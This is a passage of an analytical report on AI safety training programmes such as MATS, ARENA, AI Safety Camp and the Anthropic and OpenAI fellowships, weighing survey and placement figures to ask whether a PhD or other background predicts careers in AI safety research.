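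The response rate is excellent, since ARENA surveyed everybody who finished. The weakness is the timing, because five weeks is a short time to change careers and most participants were still applying for jobs or planning to. In round 8.0, six had a position, six were in a hiring process, eight were applying and five intended to apply. Two of the six hiring processes had begun because the participants were in the ARENA office. ARENA calls these two people "counterfactual placements", although neither had got the job yet.

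These answers also show why declared intention can't distinguish ARENA's participants from one another. Only one of the 26 didn't plan to look for a job in AI safety. ARENA selects people partly for how likely they are to pursue one, so nearly everyone who gets in has the intention. If intention matters, it has already had its effect at the application stage. BlueDot's 2022 course was more open, so it was a better place to look for an effect of intention.

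ARENA comes closest to linking background with results when it discusses skills. In round 8.0, its most academically senior, participants rated their skill in reinforcement learning, a method of training AI systems by rewarding good behaviour, at 3.0 out of 10 on arrival and 6.0 at the end. In the previous round, which had more software engineers, the ratings rose from 4.0 to 7.0. ARENA suggests that doctoral students from outside AI safety were especially aware of how much they had to learn. That sounds plausible, and the gain was the same in both rounds. But ARENA compares whole cohorts and doesn't report the ratings of doctoral and other participants separately.

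ARENA's five rounds had 143 participants, of whom 41 held or were pursuing a doctorate. If ARENA looked up where all the participants work now, it could compare those 41 with the other 102, with a margin of error of roughly 18 percentage points either way. It would need to leave out, or at least count separately, those who arrived with a job already arranged.

### An outside assessment of AI Safety Camp

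Since 2018, AI Safety Camp has put people interested in AI safety into small teams, which work on a project under a mentor for a few weeks. Its organisers paid Arb Research for an outside evaluation, which *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* presents in full. Arb's directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, were both alumni of the camp and had friends in its community, so the evaluators weren't entirely outsiders. Sam Holton, who hadn't attended the camp, carried out the investigation, but the directors and the organisers could comment on the draft.

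Holton and Yagudin first surveyed all 249 participants from every camp, and 24 (about 10%) replied. Seventeen of the 24 said they worked on AI safety or had a side project in it. Four said the camp had been pivotal in getting them into alignment research. That is 17% of those who replied, but only 1.6% of all participants if the camp was pivotal for no one else. With so few replies, the survey does little to narrow that range.

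Holton and Yagudin therefore looked up 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, whether or not they had answered the survey. Of these, 21 had published nothing before the camp and had since published work on AI or AI safety, not counting the camp project and any papers that followed from it. They then excluded people with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight, or 7.9% of the 101, who had plausibly changed course because of the camp. Their final estimate for future camps was 5% to 10%.

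Earlier research experience is the only background information in the assessment, and Holton and Yagudin use it only to decide whom to leave out. They don't say how many of the 101 had such experience, so we can't compare success rates for people with and without it. The outcome they chose wouldn't give a fair comparison anyway, because anyone who had published before the camp couldn't publish for the first time afterwards and so couldn't count as a success.

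The assessment has no figures on degrees, but it names several people who did well and gives some background on a few of them. Michael Pokorny was a software engineer at Google before the camp and later joined a safety team at OpenAI. Leech, whom the assessment presents as typical of those who credited the camp with their move into AI safety, was doing a doctorate in AI at the University of Bristol and is also one of Arb's directors. Holton and Yagudin also reproduce the organisers' list of jobs that alumni had found, including four at Apollo Research and three at the AI company Conjecture. The organisers drew up the list for a funding application, and it doesn't include what the alumni had done before.

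Getting into the early camps wasn't hard. Commenting on Arb Research's assessment, one alumnus recalled an admission rate of about 80% in 2018, and said this was possible only because nearly all applicants were serious. Holton also thought the early camps had drawn people with a stronger prior interest, which is one reason he trusted the figures for the later, online camps more. Most of those early participants may have decided to work on AI safety before they applied. Eight of the 24 people who answered the survey said that the camp had nudged them, but that they had already been heading for safety research.

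## The MATS alumni reports of 2024

BlueDot counted how many of its alumni worked on AI safety but published nothing about their degrees, whereas MATS published figures on both. In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. It reports 72 replies, a response rate of 46%.

Among the respondents, 40% had a bachelor's as their highest degree, 40% a master's and 20% a PhD. When describing their current work, 49% chose "working/interning on AI alignment/control", where control means keeping AI systems from doing harm even if their goals are wrong. Another 29% chose independent alignment research, for a total of 78% in alignment work. During or since the programme, 68% had published alignment research. The most common kind of publication, at 45%, was a post on LessWrong, an online forum where much AI safety research first appears.

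Respondents placed themselves in these categories, and the boundaries are loose. Three alumni said they worked on AI capabilities, which means making AI systems more powerful. In MATS's fuller account, one described the job as "alignment and pretraining at Anthropic" and another helped safety-minded startups at an incubator. The published statistics include only one of the three, or 1.4% of respondents, because the other two replied in September, after MATS had drawn up its figures. Including them would raise the share to 4.1%. MATS originally published 7% by mistake.

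Independent research matters most here because it covers 21 of the 56 people in alignment work. It could mean a funded project with a clear plan or a stopgap between job applications. One respondent had been applying for safety positions for years and found living on short-term grants too stressful. The 49% figure is the better measure of how many alumni had been hired.

### Alumni without a PhD

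Kidd, the head of MATS, has written that he does not believe AI safety research requires a PhD, and these figures give his view some support. Four in five respondents didn't have a PhD, and nearly four in five were doing alignment work, so many must have been doing alignment work without one.

MATS doesn't publish how many respondents with each degree work in alignment, but its percentages set limits on the number. They correspond to about 14 respondents with a PhD and 58 without, and to 56 people in alignment work and 16 in something else. If all 14 PhD holders were in alignment work, the other 42 people in alignment work would be 72% of the 58 respondents without a PhD. If fewer PhD holders were in alignment work, that percentage would be higher. The table gives the limits for each degree.

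| Highest degree | Respondents (approx.) | In alignment work, at least | In alignment work, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 29 | 13 (45%) | 29 (100%) |
| Master's | 29 | 13 (45%) | 29 (100%) |
| PhD | 14 | 0 (0%) | 14 (100%) |
| No PhD (first two rows together) | 58 | 42 (72%) | 56 (97%) |

Applying the same reasoning to publications gives at least 35 of the 58, or 60%. So the supporters' case is stronger than the 80% alone suggests. However the degrees were distributed among alumni, at least 42 people from the first four cohorts were doing alignment work in 2024 without a PhD.

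The survey doesn't show whether respondents with a doctorate did better than those without one. The success rate for PhD holders could be anything from 0% to 100%. MATS could work this out for its respondents in a few minutes, since every reply included both a degree and a current job. Even then, a comparison between groups of 14 and 58 people would have a margin of error of about 24 percentage points, so it would probably miss anything but a large difference.

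It is also unclear who belongs in the "no PhD" group, because the survey recorded the degrees people held when they answered it, which for the earliest cohort was about two years after taking part. Somebody who joined MATS as a doctoral student would count as a PhD holder if they had since graduated, but under a master's or a bachelor's if they were still working on their thesis. The respondents MATS quotes include a first-year graduate student at Oxford, someone who had gone back to a PhD at Imperial College London, and someone about to pause a PhD to join Anthropic. All three had chosen doctoral-level training, and the one joining Anthropic was presumably hired partly for research done during the PhD, so a student deciding whether to start a doctorate can hardly treat them as examples of doing without one.

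Kidd has also made a claim that seems to conflict with the supporters' case. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview from early 2026, he said that people who arrive at MATS with research experience do much better on average than those with less, though he gave no figures. He thought many people should stay in academia and get a PhD. Both of his statements can be true, because a PhD can be unnecessary and still be one of the more reliable ways to get research experience.

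### The 85 or so who did not reply

If 72 people are 46% of the alumni, there were about 157 alumni, and about 85 did not reply. What they were doing in 2024 is unknown. The share of all alumni in alignment work therefore lies between two extremes:

none of the 85 in alignment work: 56 / 157 ≈ 36%

all of the 85 in alignment work: (56 + 85) / 157 ≈ 90%

The total of 157 is an estimate. The abstract of Kidd's (2024) talk at the TAIS 2024 conference gives 213 fellows for the first five cohorts. Subtracting the 63 in the fifth leaves 150 for the first four. Using that total changes the limits to 37% and 89%, which makes little difference to the conclusions.

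Neither extreme is likely. If the people who didn't reply were half as likely as respondents to be in alignment work, the overall share would be about 57%. Counting only people who were working or interning, and leaving out independent researchers, lowers the limits to 22% and 76%.

The range is wide enough to include almost any later figure, including the 80% in permanent safety jobs that Kidd gave for all cohorts in the 2026 interview.

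When a reader asked how many alumni worked at AI companies, MATS replied that its survey data on jobs was incomplete and that it was looking up each person's employer separately, since this information was usually public.

Nobody outside MATS knows how many of the 85 had a PhD. The minimum of 42 people without a PhD still holds, but the 72% success rate applies only to respondents.

### Degrees on arrival

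MATS also wrote a retrospective after each cohort, reporting the degrees fellows held during the programme. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, describes the 63 fellows of the fifth cohort. An earlier retrospective by Rocket, Gil and colleagues describes the 60 fellows of summer 2023, the last cohort that the alumni survey covered.

| | Summer 2023 cohort | Winter 2023–24 cohort | 2024 survey respondents |
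|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 63 | 72 |
| Had a PhD | 13% | 10% | 20% |
| Had or were pursuing a PhD | 23% | 28% | not stated |
| Studying for any degree | 30% | 48% | not stated |

Another 17% of the winter cohort had a master's as their highest degree. The share with a finished PhD fell between the two cohorts, while the share who had or were pursuing one rose. Whether MATS was becoming more academic therefore depends on how one counts doctoral students. The 10% and 28% figures describe the same 63 people.

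PhD holders made up 20% of survey respondents, twice their share of the winter cohort. This doesn't show that they are more likely to stay in the field, because the survey's results included nobody from the winter cohort. The 20% is also a share of everyone who replied, including the 16 people who were not doing alignment work, so it isn't the share of PhD holders among successful alumni.

The summer 2023 cohort is a fairer comparison, since its members were among the alumni surveyed, but it was only one of four cohorts. The earlier three may have had more PhD holders, and some alumni probably finished doctorates between taking part and answering. Those with a PhD may also have replied more often. If 13% of all 157 alumni had a PhD (about 20 people) and 14 of them replied, their response rate was 70%, against 42% for everybody else. That gap would produce the 20% share among respondents even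 if having a PhD made no difference to anyone's career. With only eight PhD holders in one cohort and six in the other, chance alone could also move these shares by several points.

The winter cohort also shows why a MATS participant's bachelor's degree may be a poor guide to their experience. MATS accepted 15% of 429 applicants. It told them that its ideal candidate had done postgraduate-level technical research, although some mentors would accept engineering experience instead. Mentors' acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33%, and most mentors set demanding selection tasks. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, asked for about ten hours of research on an open problem.

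For one measure of ability, Rocket and colleagues give figures for both applicants and the people accepted. Forty percent of the accepted fellows had a perfect score on a general programming test, compared with 15% of applicants. If both figures refer to people who took the test, a perfect scorer was nearly four times as likely to get in as somebody with a lower score:

(0.40 / 0.15) / (0.60 / 0.85) ≈ 3.8

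MATS could test only 20% to 32% of each mentor's applicants, and mentors chose whom to test after reading the applications, so the true figure could be quite different. Still, a similar comparison for degrees would be useful, and the 2024 reports don't have one.

### What happened to the winter cohort

At the end of the winter programme, 50 of the 63 fellows applied to continue their research in an extension phase, MATS 5.1, which ran from April to July 2024. MATS accepted 36 of them. It looked for a mentor's endorsement, a good research plan and outside funding, so anyone who got in had already persuaded a mentor and usually a grantmaker.

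MATS followed up about five months later and got 18 replies, from half of the group. The table converts the follow-up's percentages into numbers of people and applies the same calculation as for the alumni survey.

| Situation in December 2024 | Respondents (of 18) | Possible share of all 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time on AI safety | 11 (61%) | 31% to 81% |
| Independent research | 6 (33%) | 17% to 67% |
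| Pursuing a PhD | 4 (22%) | 11% to 61% |
| No job | 3 (17%) | 8% to 58% |

The rows overlap because a PhD student can also be working full-time on AI safety. MATS warns that the sample is small and that the alumni who chose to respond may not be representative. It also says the results matched what staff had heard informally from alumni, but this is only partly reassuring because staff are more likely to hear from people who stay in touch.

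The table lists a PhD as something people did after the programme. MATS says that two fellows carried out their first-choice plan by "entering or continuing" a doctorate, but only a fellow who was continuing one already had it as part of their background on arrival. About 18% of the winter cohort were already doctoral students, so some of the four had probably just returned to their departments. The 22% is therefore not evidence that a doctorate helps people succeed, or that MATS leads people to do one.

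Three-quarters of extension fellows had published their results, whether as a conference paper, a blog post or a codebase. MATS gives two figures for the share with a paper accepted at a conference. In its summary, the figure is 57% of those who published, which would be about 43% of the group. Later, it is 57% of the whole cohort, for peer-reviewed papers. "Published" can mean anything from a LessWrong post to a reviewed paper, and a background that helps with one may not help with the other. The 75% is also not good evidence that the programme had improved on the 68% in the alumni survey. The extension took only fellows whose research was going well enough to continue, and then gave them four months to write it up.

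Jobs at AI companies were harder to get than mentors had expected. Halfway through the winter programme, mentors assessed 56 fellows and thought 23 of them (41%) could get an offer from an AI company's safety team within a year if they wanted one. They thought 43 could publish a first-author paper at a top conference. In December, MATS could not identify anyone who had aimed for a leading AI company and clearly got what they wanted. One person had joined such a company, in a technical job outside safety. The follow-up reached only 18 people and came a little before the year was up, so the forecasts may have been more accurate than this suggests. Neither the forecasts nor the results are broken down by degree.

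In a survey at the end of the extension, with 16 replies, most fellows were worried about whether they had enough technical skill and experience. They mentioned that leading companies ask for three to five years of software or machine-learning engineering. Some were unsure whether to do a PhD or go into industry. When MATS discussed the three people without jobs, it listed thin backup plans and gaps in technical skill or research experience among the common reasons for getting stuck. This is the closest the 2024 reports come to linking people's backgrounds to their outcomes, and it rests on three cases and the staff's impressions.

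### What alumni credited to MATS

Of the alumni who had published, 78% said the publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. (MATS writes "78% of respondents", but that would be 56 people, and only about 49 had published anything.) MATS doesn't say how many gave each answer, so we can't tell how many thought their publication probably depended on the programme.

Far fewer people reported that MATS had sped up their work. Ten percent said it had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. Someone who believes a paper would never have existed without MATS can't sensibly say how much sooner it appeared, which may explain why these figures are low for a programme whose head says it aims to accelerate careers more than to convert people to the field. The answers were also not very careful. One alumnus, who had organised two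 conferences, said that MATS had sped up the conferences by less than six months, that it had sped them up by more than six months, and that they probably wouldn't have happened without it.

The largest claims are about new organisations. One respondent wrote that Apollo Research "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". The founder of Timaeus, a research group, guessed more cautiously that something like its research agenda would have come about anyway, but more than a year later. Two other respondents credited MATS with a role in founding Cadenza Labs and PRISM Eval. Founders know best how their organisations began, so these accounts deserve some weight. But a programme is also most likely to publish stories like these, and they don't show how many alumni tried to start something and failed.

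Of the respondents, 54% had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer. When asked how MATS had helped, about half of the alumni who answered said it improved their research or technical skills, and 38% said it gave them credentials that employers could recognise. These credentials are probably worth more to people who arrive without a PhD, since a PhD is already one. MATS had the data to check this but didn't report it.

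Thirty percent of alumni would have taken part with no stipend. This could mean that they were so committed to the field that they would have found a way in regardless, or equally that they valued the programme highly. Rocket and colleagues point out in the winter retrospective that people may also be more willing to give up money in hindsight than when they had rent to pay.

The retrospectives have better evidence on what fellows would otherwise have done, which is one of the few answers MATS links to education. In the winter cohort, eight fellows expected that without MATS they would have been doing alignment research under another mentor. Seven of them were students, including four undergraduates. In summer 2023, 13 fellows expected to have been doing mentored research of some kind, and ten of them were students. Across both cohorts, 17 of the 21 were students, compared with about eight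 if students had been no more likely than other fellows to have such an alternative.

These numbers are small, and they rest on fellows' guesses about what they would have done that summer or winter without MATS. But the pattern appears in both cohorts, and an obvious explanation is that universities supply supervisors. A fellow from a software job was more likely to be giving up a salary and less likely to have had anybody to learn research from. If so, MATS may have made more difference to the people with the least academic background, even if they had lower success rates afterwards. Nobody has tested this, and MATS's survey would be a reasonable place to start.

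MATS also asked alumni whether the programme had harmed any of their outcomes. Many said no. The complaints it published mostly concern what people had given up to attend, so they depend on where they started:

- A doctoral student said that leaving for a while to do unrelated work had slightly affected relations with their supervisor.
- A former machine-learning engineer thought they would have become a better engineer by staying in their job, where the technical problems were harder.
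- Another alumnus would have spent more time learning to code.
- Someone who now expected to go into technical research because of MATS was less than 70% sure that this was a good thing.

One person called the experience slightly negative overall. It had left them feeling they had no place in the AI safety community, and they had become less involved, although they didn't think this was entirely MATS's fault. Some of the 85 people who didn't reply may have had similar experiences.

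## Research residencies and what employers say they hire for

MATS fellows who want a job at an AI company have to find one after the programme. Anthropic and OpenAI run their own programmes and can hire participants directly, so they know how many they hired without a survey. Constellation, which runs a research centre in Berkeley, California, offers the Astra Fellowship, whose mentors work at organisations that often hire the fellows. Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on technical AI safety, ran bootcamps before the Anthropic and Constellation programmes existed.

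| Programme | Stated entry requirements | Participants | Later hired | With papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows Program | Fluent Python; no PhD, machine-learning experience or papers needed | over 200 since early 2025 | over 35% joined Anthropic | over 65% published work |
| OpenAI Residency | No degree or work history needed; hard tests in maths and coding | about 30 a year | "really high", no figure | no figure |
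| Astra Fellowship, technical stream | Python; basic knowledge of machine learning and AI safety | no figure | over 80% of Astra's first cohort work full-time in AI safety, for any employer | no figure |
| Redwood's bootcamp (MLAB) | Aimed at people interested in AI alignment | 28 in the first round, about 40 places in the second | "several" from the first round | not a research programme |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Constellation don't publish their participants' degrees, fields or years of work, so outsiders can't calculate a success rate for any background. Their entry requirements show only who may apply.

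### Anthropic's changing figures

Anthropic planned a first cohort of 10 to 15 fellows for March 2025. It mainly wanted mid-career technical people who were moving into AI safety, although anyone could apply. It aimed for every fellow to produce a paper as first or joint first author.

In an announcement for the 2026 cohorts, Anthropic reported that over 80% of fellows in the first cohort had produced papers and over 40% had joined the company full-time. If the cohort was the planned size, "over 40%" means at least five to seven people. Anthropic's job advertisement for the same 2026 cohorts gives 40% as the share of fellows who received an offer, which would match the share hired only if everyone accepted. It also attributes both figures to "previous cohorts", while another version of the advertisement, reproduced by the University of Chicago, attributes the 80% to just one earlier cohort.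 Thomas-Walters notes this kind of discrepancy in *Do AI safety talent programmes work* but does not name the programmes.

Anthropic's latest figures are lower, with over 65% of fellows having published work and over 35% hired. If both figures cover about 200 people, at least 130 fellows published and at least 70 were hired. The rates could have fallen without the fellows getting worse, since some may still have been writing up their work and "published" may be a stricter test than "produced papers". Anthropic also had to find jobs for about 70 people instead of about six. The newer figures are the better guide because they cover many more people.

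Anthropic says it has had successful fellows from physics, mathematics, computer science and cybersecurity, but doesn't say how many came from each field. Applicants don't need a PhD. Kidd, speaking on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, thought the programme had accepted only about 2% of applicants. Anthropic's advertisement lists experience of machine-learning research and open-source contributions among the things strong candidates may have. So the programme doesn't require machine-learning experience, but with so few places, it probably helps.

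Future hiring rates may also be harder to interpret. According to *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program*, a careers notice from USC's Viterbi engineering school, the tracks starting in January 2027 include reinforcement learning and the performance of machine-learning systems as well as safety. A fellow from one of the non-safety tracks who joins Anthropic may not be taking a safety job.

### The OpenAI Residency

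OpenAI started its residency in April 2022 for researchers and engineers who didn't yet work on AI. It replaced two earlier programmes, including Scholars, which had looked for people studying for PhDs and other higher degrees. Jackie Hehir, who runs the residency, explained its admissions in an information session published by OpenAI (2025).

OpenAI's residency has no formal education or work experience requirements, and it has hired professional poker players because they were good at statistics. But it tests every applicant in maths and coding, and Hehir said the technical bar was as high as for permanent staff, with less emphasis on machine learning. She looks for people with "somewhat established careers in research" in another subject, and wants to see a portfolio. The former resident who joined her for the session had studied mathematics and spent several years as a researcher at hedge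 funds. So although the programme doesn't require a degree, it selects heavily for things that people often acquire while getting one.

Hehir tells people whose main research is already in AI to apply for ordinary jobs instead of the residency. This leaves out most people with a doctorate in machine learning, the qualification closest to the work, so even a published list of residents' degrees would show little about how much OpenAI values that doctorate.

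Hehir wouldn't give the exact share of residents who stay. She said it was very high but below 100%, and that everyone who got an offer had accepted it. Fortune reported that nearly every resident who performs well receives an offer, but this is nearly circular because OpenAI decides who has performed well.

Many of these jobs also fall outside AI safety. Residents can join any research team, and when Hehir spoke these included the teams behind OpenAI's image and video generators. Papers would also be a poor measure of success because, by her account, much of the research is extremely confidential. OpenAI now has a separate Safety Fellowship and expects each fellow to produce a paper, benchmark or dataset. It puts research ability ahead of credentials when selecting fellows, but requires applicants to name people who can vouch for them.

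### Astra and Redwood's bootcamps

Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* page reports the highest figure of the group, with over 80% of the first cohort now working full-time in AI safety at organisations that include Redwood, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. An announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, also called *Astra Fellowship*, reports that 80% "landed" such jobs after the programme. Only the second figure would include someone who took a safety job and left a year later.

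Constellation doesn't give the size of the first cohort, and the figure is getting old. Its *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*, the call for a programme that began in September 2026, still cites the first cohort's figure, although another cohort had started in January 2026.

Constellation says that applicants don't need earlier AI safety experience and that many of its most impactful fellows came from neighbouring fields, but its requirements differ by stream. For the technical stream, it asks for basic knowledge, though some mentors prefer advanced knowledge of AI safety and machine learning. For the strategy and governance stream, it looks for people who already know a lot about catastrophic risks from AI. Those it sought included mid-career professionals with "meaningful prior exposure to AI safety", perhaps through another fellowship.

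Redwood Research's Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp, or MLAB, taught technical skills and didn't ask participants to produce research. Redwood says in *Apply to the second iteration of the ML for Alignment* that several of the 28 people in the first round, in January 2022, were now working full-time on alignment. Applications for the second round closed in May, so they had made the move within months, but "several" could mean three people or ten. The syllabus outlasted the bootcamp, as ARENA based its own curriculum partly on it.

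### When the host is also the employer

Anthropic's 35% isn't comparable with the 49% of MATS survey respondents who were working or interning in alignment in 2024. The MATS figure includes alumni working for any employer in the field, whereas Anthropic's includes only the fellows it hired itself. Anthropic says it has helped "many more" fellows into safety work elsewhere, so the share working in the field could be much higher than 35%.

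The difference matters for backgrounds because the host's preferences determine who succeeds. Suppose a company takes 30 software engineers and 10 physicists as fellows, and prefers to hire people who have worked on large codebases. It hires 15 of the engineers and two of the physicists, and another three physicists find safety jobs elsewhere. The company would report hiring rates of 50% for engineers and 20% for physicists, even though half of each group went into AI safety. The gap reflects one company's needs and doesn't show which group did better research.

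Admission can also hide the preference, as in other selective programmes. If the company admits only physicists who code as well as its engineers, it may then hire both groups at the same rate. OpenAI's residency probably works somewhat like this, since it tests applicants to the same standard as permanent staff and matches each resident with a team before they arrive.

Hosts also choose people who want to stay. Anthropic's advertisement lists interest in a full-time job at the company among the signs of a good fit, and Hehir hopes that residents will remain. These preferences raise the hiring rate without improving anyone's research ability. The number of vacancies also affects the rate. Kidd said in early 2026 that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size every year. If the company stopped recruiting, the rate would fall to zero even if the fellows were just as good.

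Anthropic and OpenAI could learn much more from their own records than they have published. They know the backgrounds of the fellows or residents they hired, those they turned down, and the staff they recruited through ordinary hiring. They could compare how well former fellows with and without a doctorate do a year into the job. This would still rely on each company's own idea of good work, but it would at least separate doing well from being hired.

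### What employers told MATS

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS Research, which wanted to know how to prepare its fellows for jobs. The interviewees came from AI companies, non-profits, think tanks, government bodies and funders. Most interviews covered technical work, so the findings on policy jobs rest on fewer interviews.

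Teichman heard most about a shortage of supervisors. Organisations may have the money to hire junior researchers, but each senior researcher can supervise only a few well. An organisation that can't spare anyone to train a newcomer will look for people who need very little help, usually experienced researchers who can choose their own problems and contribute straight away. Some larger organisations could have supervised more people but couldn't get approval for the posts.

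Kidd described the same problem from the employers' side on the podcast. Hiring managers tell MATS that they have the money and the need but can't find people who meet their standard. They ask whether a new person is good enough to justify the extra management, and whether that person could soon manage others. He said some managers at OpenAI had 10 to 20 people reporting to them, and one at Anthropic had 18. A beginner who needs an hour of help a day would be hard to fit into a team like that.

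Employers rely most on having worked with the candidate, or on a strong recommendation from a colleague they trust, because a bad hire takes up so much scarce supervision. According to Teichman, these count for more than credentials, interviews or even publications. Ordinary academic references count for little, and one complaint in the report is that "every professor says their students are brilliant". Somebody with a new physics doctorate whose referees are all physicists may therefore be in much the same position as somebody without a doctorate.

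The large AI companies also have production jobs that outsiders can rarely get. Engineers in these jobs build safety researchers' successful methods into products, where a change that reduces harmful answers must not make the model worse at coding or following instructions. Teichman found that the companies fill these jobs mostly with engineers they already employ, who know the systems. People can't learn this work outside such a company, and it takes senior software skills that usually come from years in industry. Fellows from outside have a better chance at the research jobs, especially if they know a particular area such as testing language models.

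Teichman calls his report "a synthesis of interview impressions, not a quantitative study". He doesn't say how many of the 23 held each view, and some of them were funders, who may not have hired a researcher for years. People may also describe their hiring more flatteringly than their choices justify. MATS picked the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, which probably favoured those that already deal with MATS.

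MATS also has an interest in the answer. The report concludes that fellowships play a crucial part in hiring, and it ends with a request for donations to the next one. But the finding about supervisors is more believable because it isn't especially convenient for an organisation that trains junior researchers by the hundred. The review in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reaches the same conclusion about senior people, but it draws heavily on Teichman's interviews, so the two shouldn't count as independent evidence. When a reader asked how well MATS's similar 2024 report had held up, the reply was that nobody had formally checked.

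### What this does to seniority

If employers prefer experienced people, experienced people will have higher placement rates, whether or not they do better research. For example, two researchers might do equally good work if the less experienced one got three hours of supervision a week. An employer with another supervisor might hire both, but one with no supervision to spare would hire only the more experienced one. The programme's report would then list one success and one failure, and a reader may conclude that experience makes people better researchers.

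Employers' preference for experienced people is reasonable, because working without much help is a real ability and an organisation short of supervisors gets more from people who have it. The reason for the preference hardly matters to someone deciding whether to spend another few years in industry or academia before applying, because the experience helps them get hired either way. It matters more to a programme deciding whom to admit, because the senior people who are easiest to place may also be the ones the programme helps least.

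Interviewees talked much more about seniority than about degrees, and the two are different. A doctorate gives people practice in choosing and finishing a research project, which is close to the independence employers want, but it seldom involves the years of work on a large commercial codebase that the production jobs require. A software engineer with ten years' experience and no research could be senior for one vacancy and a beginner for another. If the interviewees describe their hiring accurately, the kind of work a person has done should predict placement better than their highest degree. None of the residencies has published the data to test this.

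Teichman's interviewees expected the preference for experience to grow. They had found that senior engineers get more out of AI coding tools because they notice badly designed code, which junior engineers often accept and somebody has to rewrite later. They expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years. Kidd was more hopeful about young people, who he thought had a strong chance of being unusually good with the newest tools because they had been using them constantly. Both could be right, since using a tool quickly and judging its output are different skills, but neither account includes measurements.

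### Earning a reference

The same interviews also suggest that fellowships can help junior people get hired, because a senior researcher watches them work for months and can then give the kind of recommendation employers trust. Michael Chen worked with METR, an organisation that tests AI models, during Astra and joined its policy team immediately afterwards. Aryan Bhatt worked under Buck Shlegeris of Redwood, later took a job there, and now runs a team and mentors for Astra. Both examples come from Constellation's own page. If fellowships generally help junior people in this way, the gap in placement between senior and junior people should be smaller among fellows than among all job applicants.

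A few months may be too short for a mentor to judge a candidate reliably. Some employers told Teichman that three-month projects often fail to distinguish people who can work independently from those who do well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials so that they could assess four or five times as many candidates, even though each would produce less research. Those employers cared much more about identifying good people than about training them.

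References can also be biased. In the discussion around *Evaluations of new AI safety researchers can be noisy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one contributor pointed out that many safety researchers think some of their colleagues' work is useless or even harmful, and that it is easy to confuse an opinion of a project with an opinion of the person doing it. A junior fellow could get a lukewarm reference because the referee disliked the research topic. Teichman's interviewees suggested that every mentor rate fellows' judgement, speed, communication and independence on a standard form. This would make references easier to compare, but it wouldn't remove this bias.

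Applicants also need references to get into the programmes. Anthropic checks them, and Constellation asks for at least two, preferably including one from somebody in its own network. *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations* found that references from AI safety organisations were the strongest signal of whether a MATS applicant would be ranked in the later part of selection. Some of the advantage therefore goes to people who had already met researchers whose references help, perhaps through a university group or an earlier course, and a table of degrees would not show those connections.

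## Who was admitted to MATS in 2026

*MATS fellow selection*, a set of analyses dated 10 May 2026, compares the applicants mentors wanted for the summer 2026 cohort (10.0) with everyone else who applied. It uses MATS's records on rejected applicants. Anthropic, OpenAI and Constellation publish nothing about the backgrounds of the people they reject. The cohort's fellows had no mentor ratings yet, so the comparison covers who got in, which may differ from who did well.

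### Where the analyses come from

The analyses are unsigned, but they presumably come from MATS staff or somebody working for MATS, because they use internal application records and recommend changes for the next round. An AI system probably wrote part of them. The notes to one analysis cite a file called CLAUDE.md, the usual name for the instructions people give to Anthropic's coding agent, and the overview mentions saving a software problem to "project memory".

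Several of the written summaries contradict the tables. One describes a shrinking share of applicants with doctorates, but the table next to it shows that share rising in every cohort except the last. The tables are mostly consistent with one another, which suggests that ordinary code produced the numbers and the mistakes came in with the commentary. Where a summary and a table disagree, the table is the safer guide.

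### From 2,203 applicants to 126 offers

In earlier rounds, each mentor or mentor team reviewed their own applicants. For cohort 10.0, MATS first reviewed all applicants centrally, and it gives the numbers in *How many applicants made it to each stage?*

| Step | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed a first screening by a large language model | 1,991 | 90% |
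| Reached mentors | 804 | 36% |
| Chosen by at least one mentor or team | 189 | 9% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 6% |

"Chosen" here means that a mentor or team included the person in its ranking of people it would take. The 63 people who were ranked but got no offer went on a waiting list.

According to the commentary, about 600 people reached mentors, but the table lists 804. The 600 probably covers only the empirical track, for people who run experiments on AI models, which had 638 applicants at that stage. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* gives another figure, 1,059 people who applied to at least one mentor or team, and doesn't explain the difference. An applicant who reaches the mentors could therefore estimate their chance of an offer at 21%, 16% or 12%, using 600, 804 or 1,059 respectively.

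Most rejections came before mentors were involved. The central review rejected 1,187 people after the first screening, and mentors then turned down another 615.

Offer rates also differed by track. About 6% of applicants to the empirical track got an offer, compared with 5% each for theory and technical governance, 4% for policy and strategy, and 2% for compute infrastructure. Applicants could choose several tracks, so some people counted in the theory figure may have got their offer for empirical work.

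### How MATS scored applicants

For the empirical track, a language model graded each applicant's materials, and MATS combined the grades into one score:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution is weighted 50% machine-learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. The formula doesn't include degrees, so a doctorate could help only by improving one of the grades. It does include field of research. MATS multiplied the research grade by 1.0 if an applicant's past research was directly relevant to the work they were applying for, 0.85 if it was in an adjacent area, and 0.60 if it was distant.

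Scores run from 0 to 4. Somebody with a 4 on every part and directly relevant research gets the maximum:

0.50 × 4 × 1.0 + 0.35 × 4 + 0.15 × 4 = 4.0

With the same grades and research in a distant field, the score falls to 3.2:

0.50 × 4 × 0.60 + 0.35 × 4 + 0.15 × 4 = 3.2

Applicants lose points for coming from a distant field, and the strongest researchers lose the most. Someone with a research grade of 2 loses 0.4 points, while someone with a 4 loses 0.8. These deductions are large compared with the gap between applicants who advanced and those who didn't. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that empirical applicants who reached mentors had an average score of 2.46, while those turned down before that stage averaged 1.78, a gap of 0.68.

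MATS chose the weights and multipliers by judgement. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* tests them against mentors' choices and finds no set of multipliers that does much better. But it tries only values from 0.4 to 0.7 for distant research and never removes the discount, so it can't show whether mentors would have wanted more people from distant fields than the score let through.

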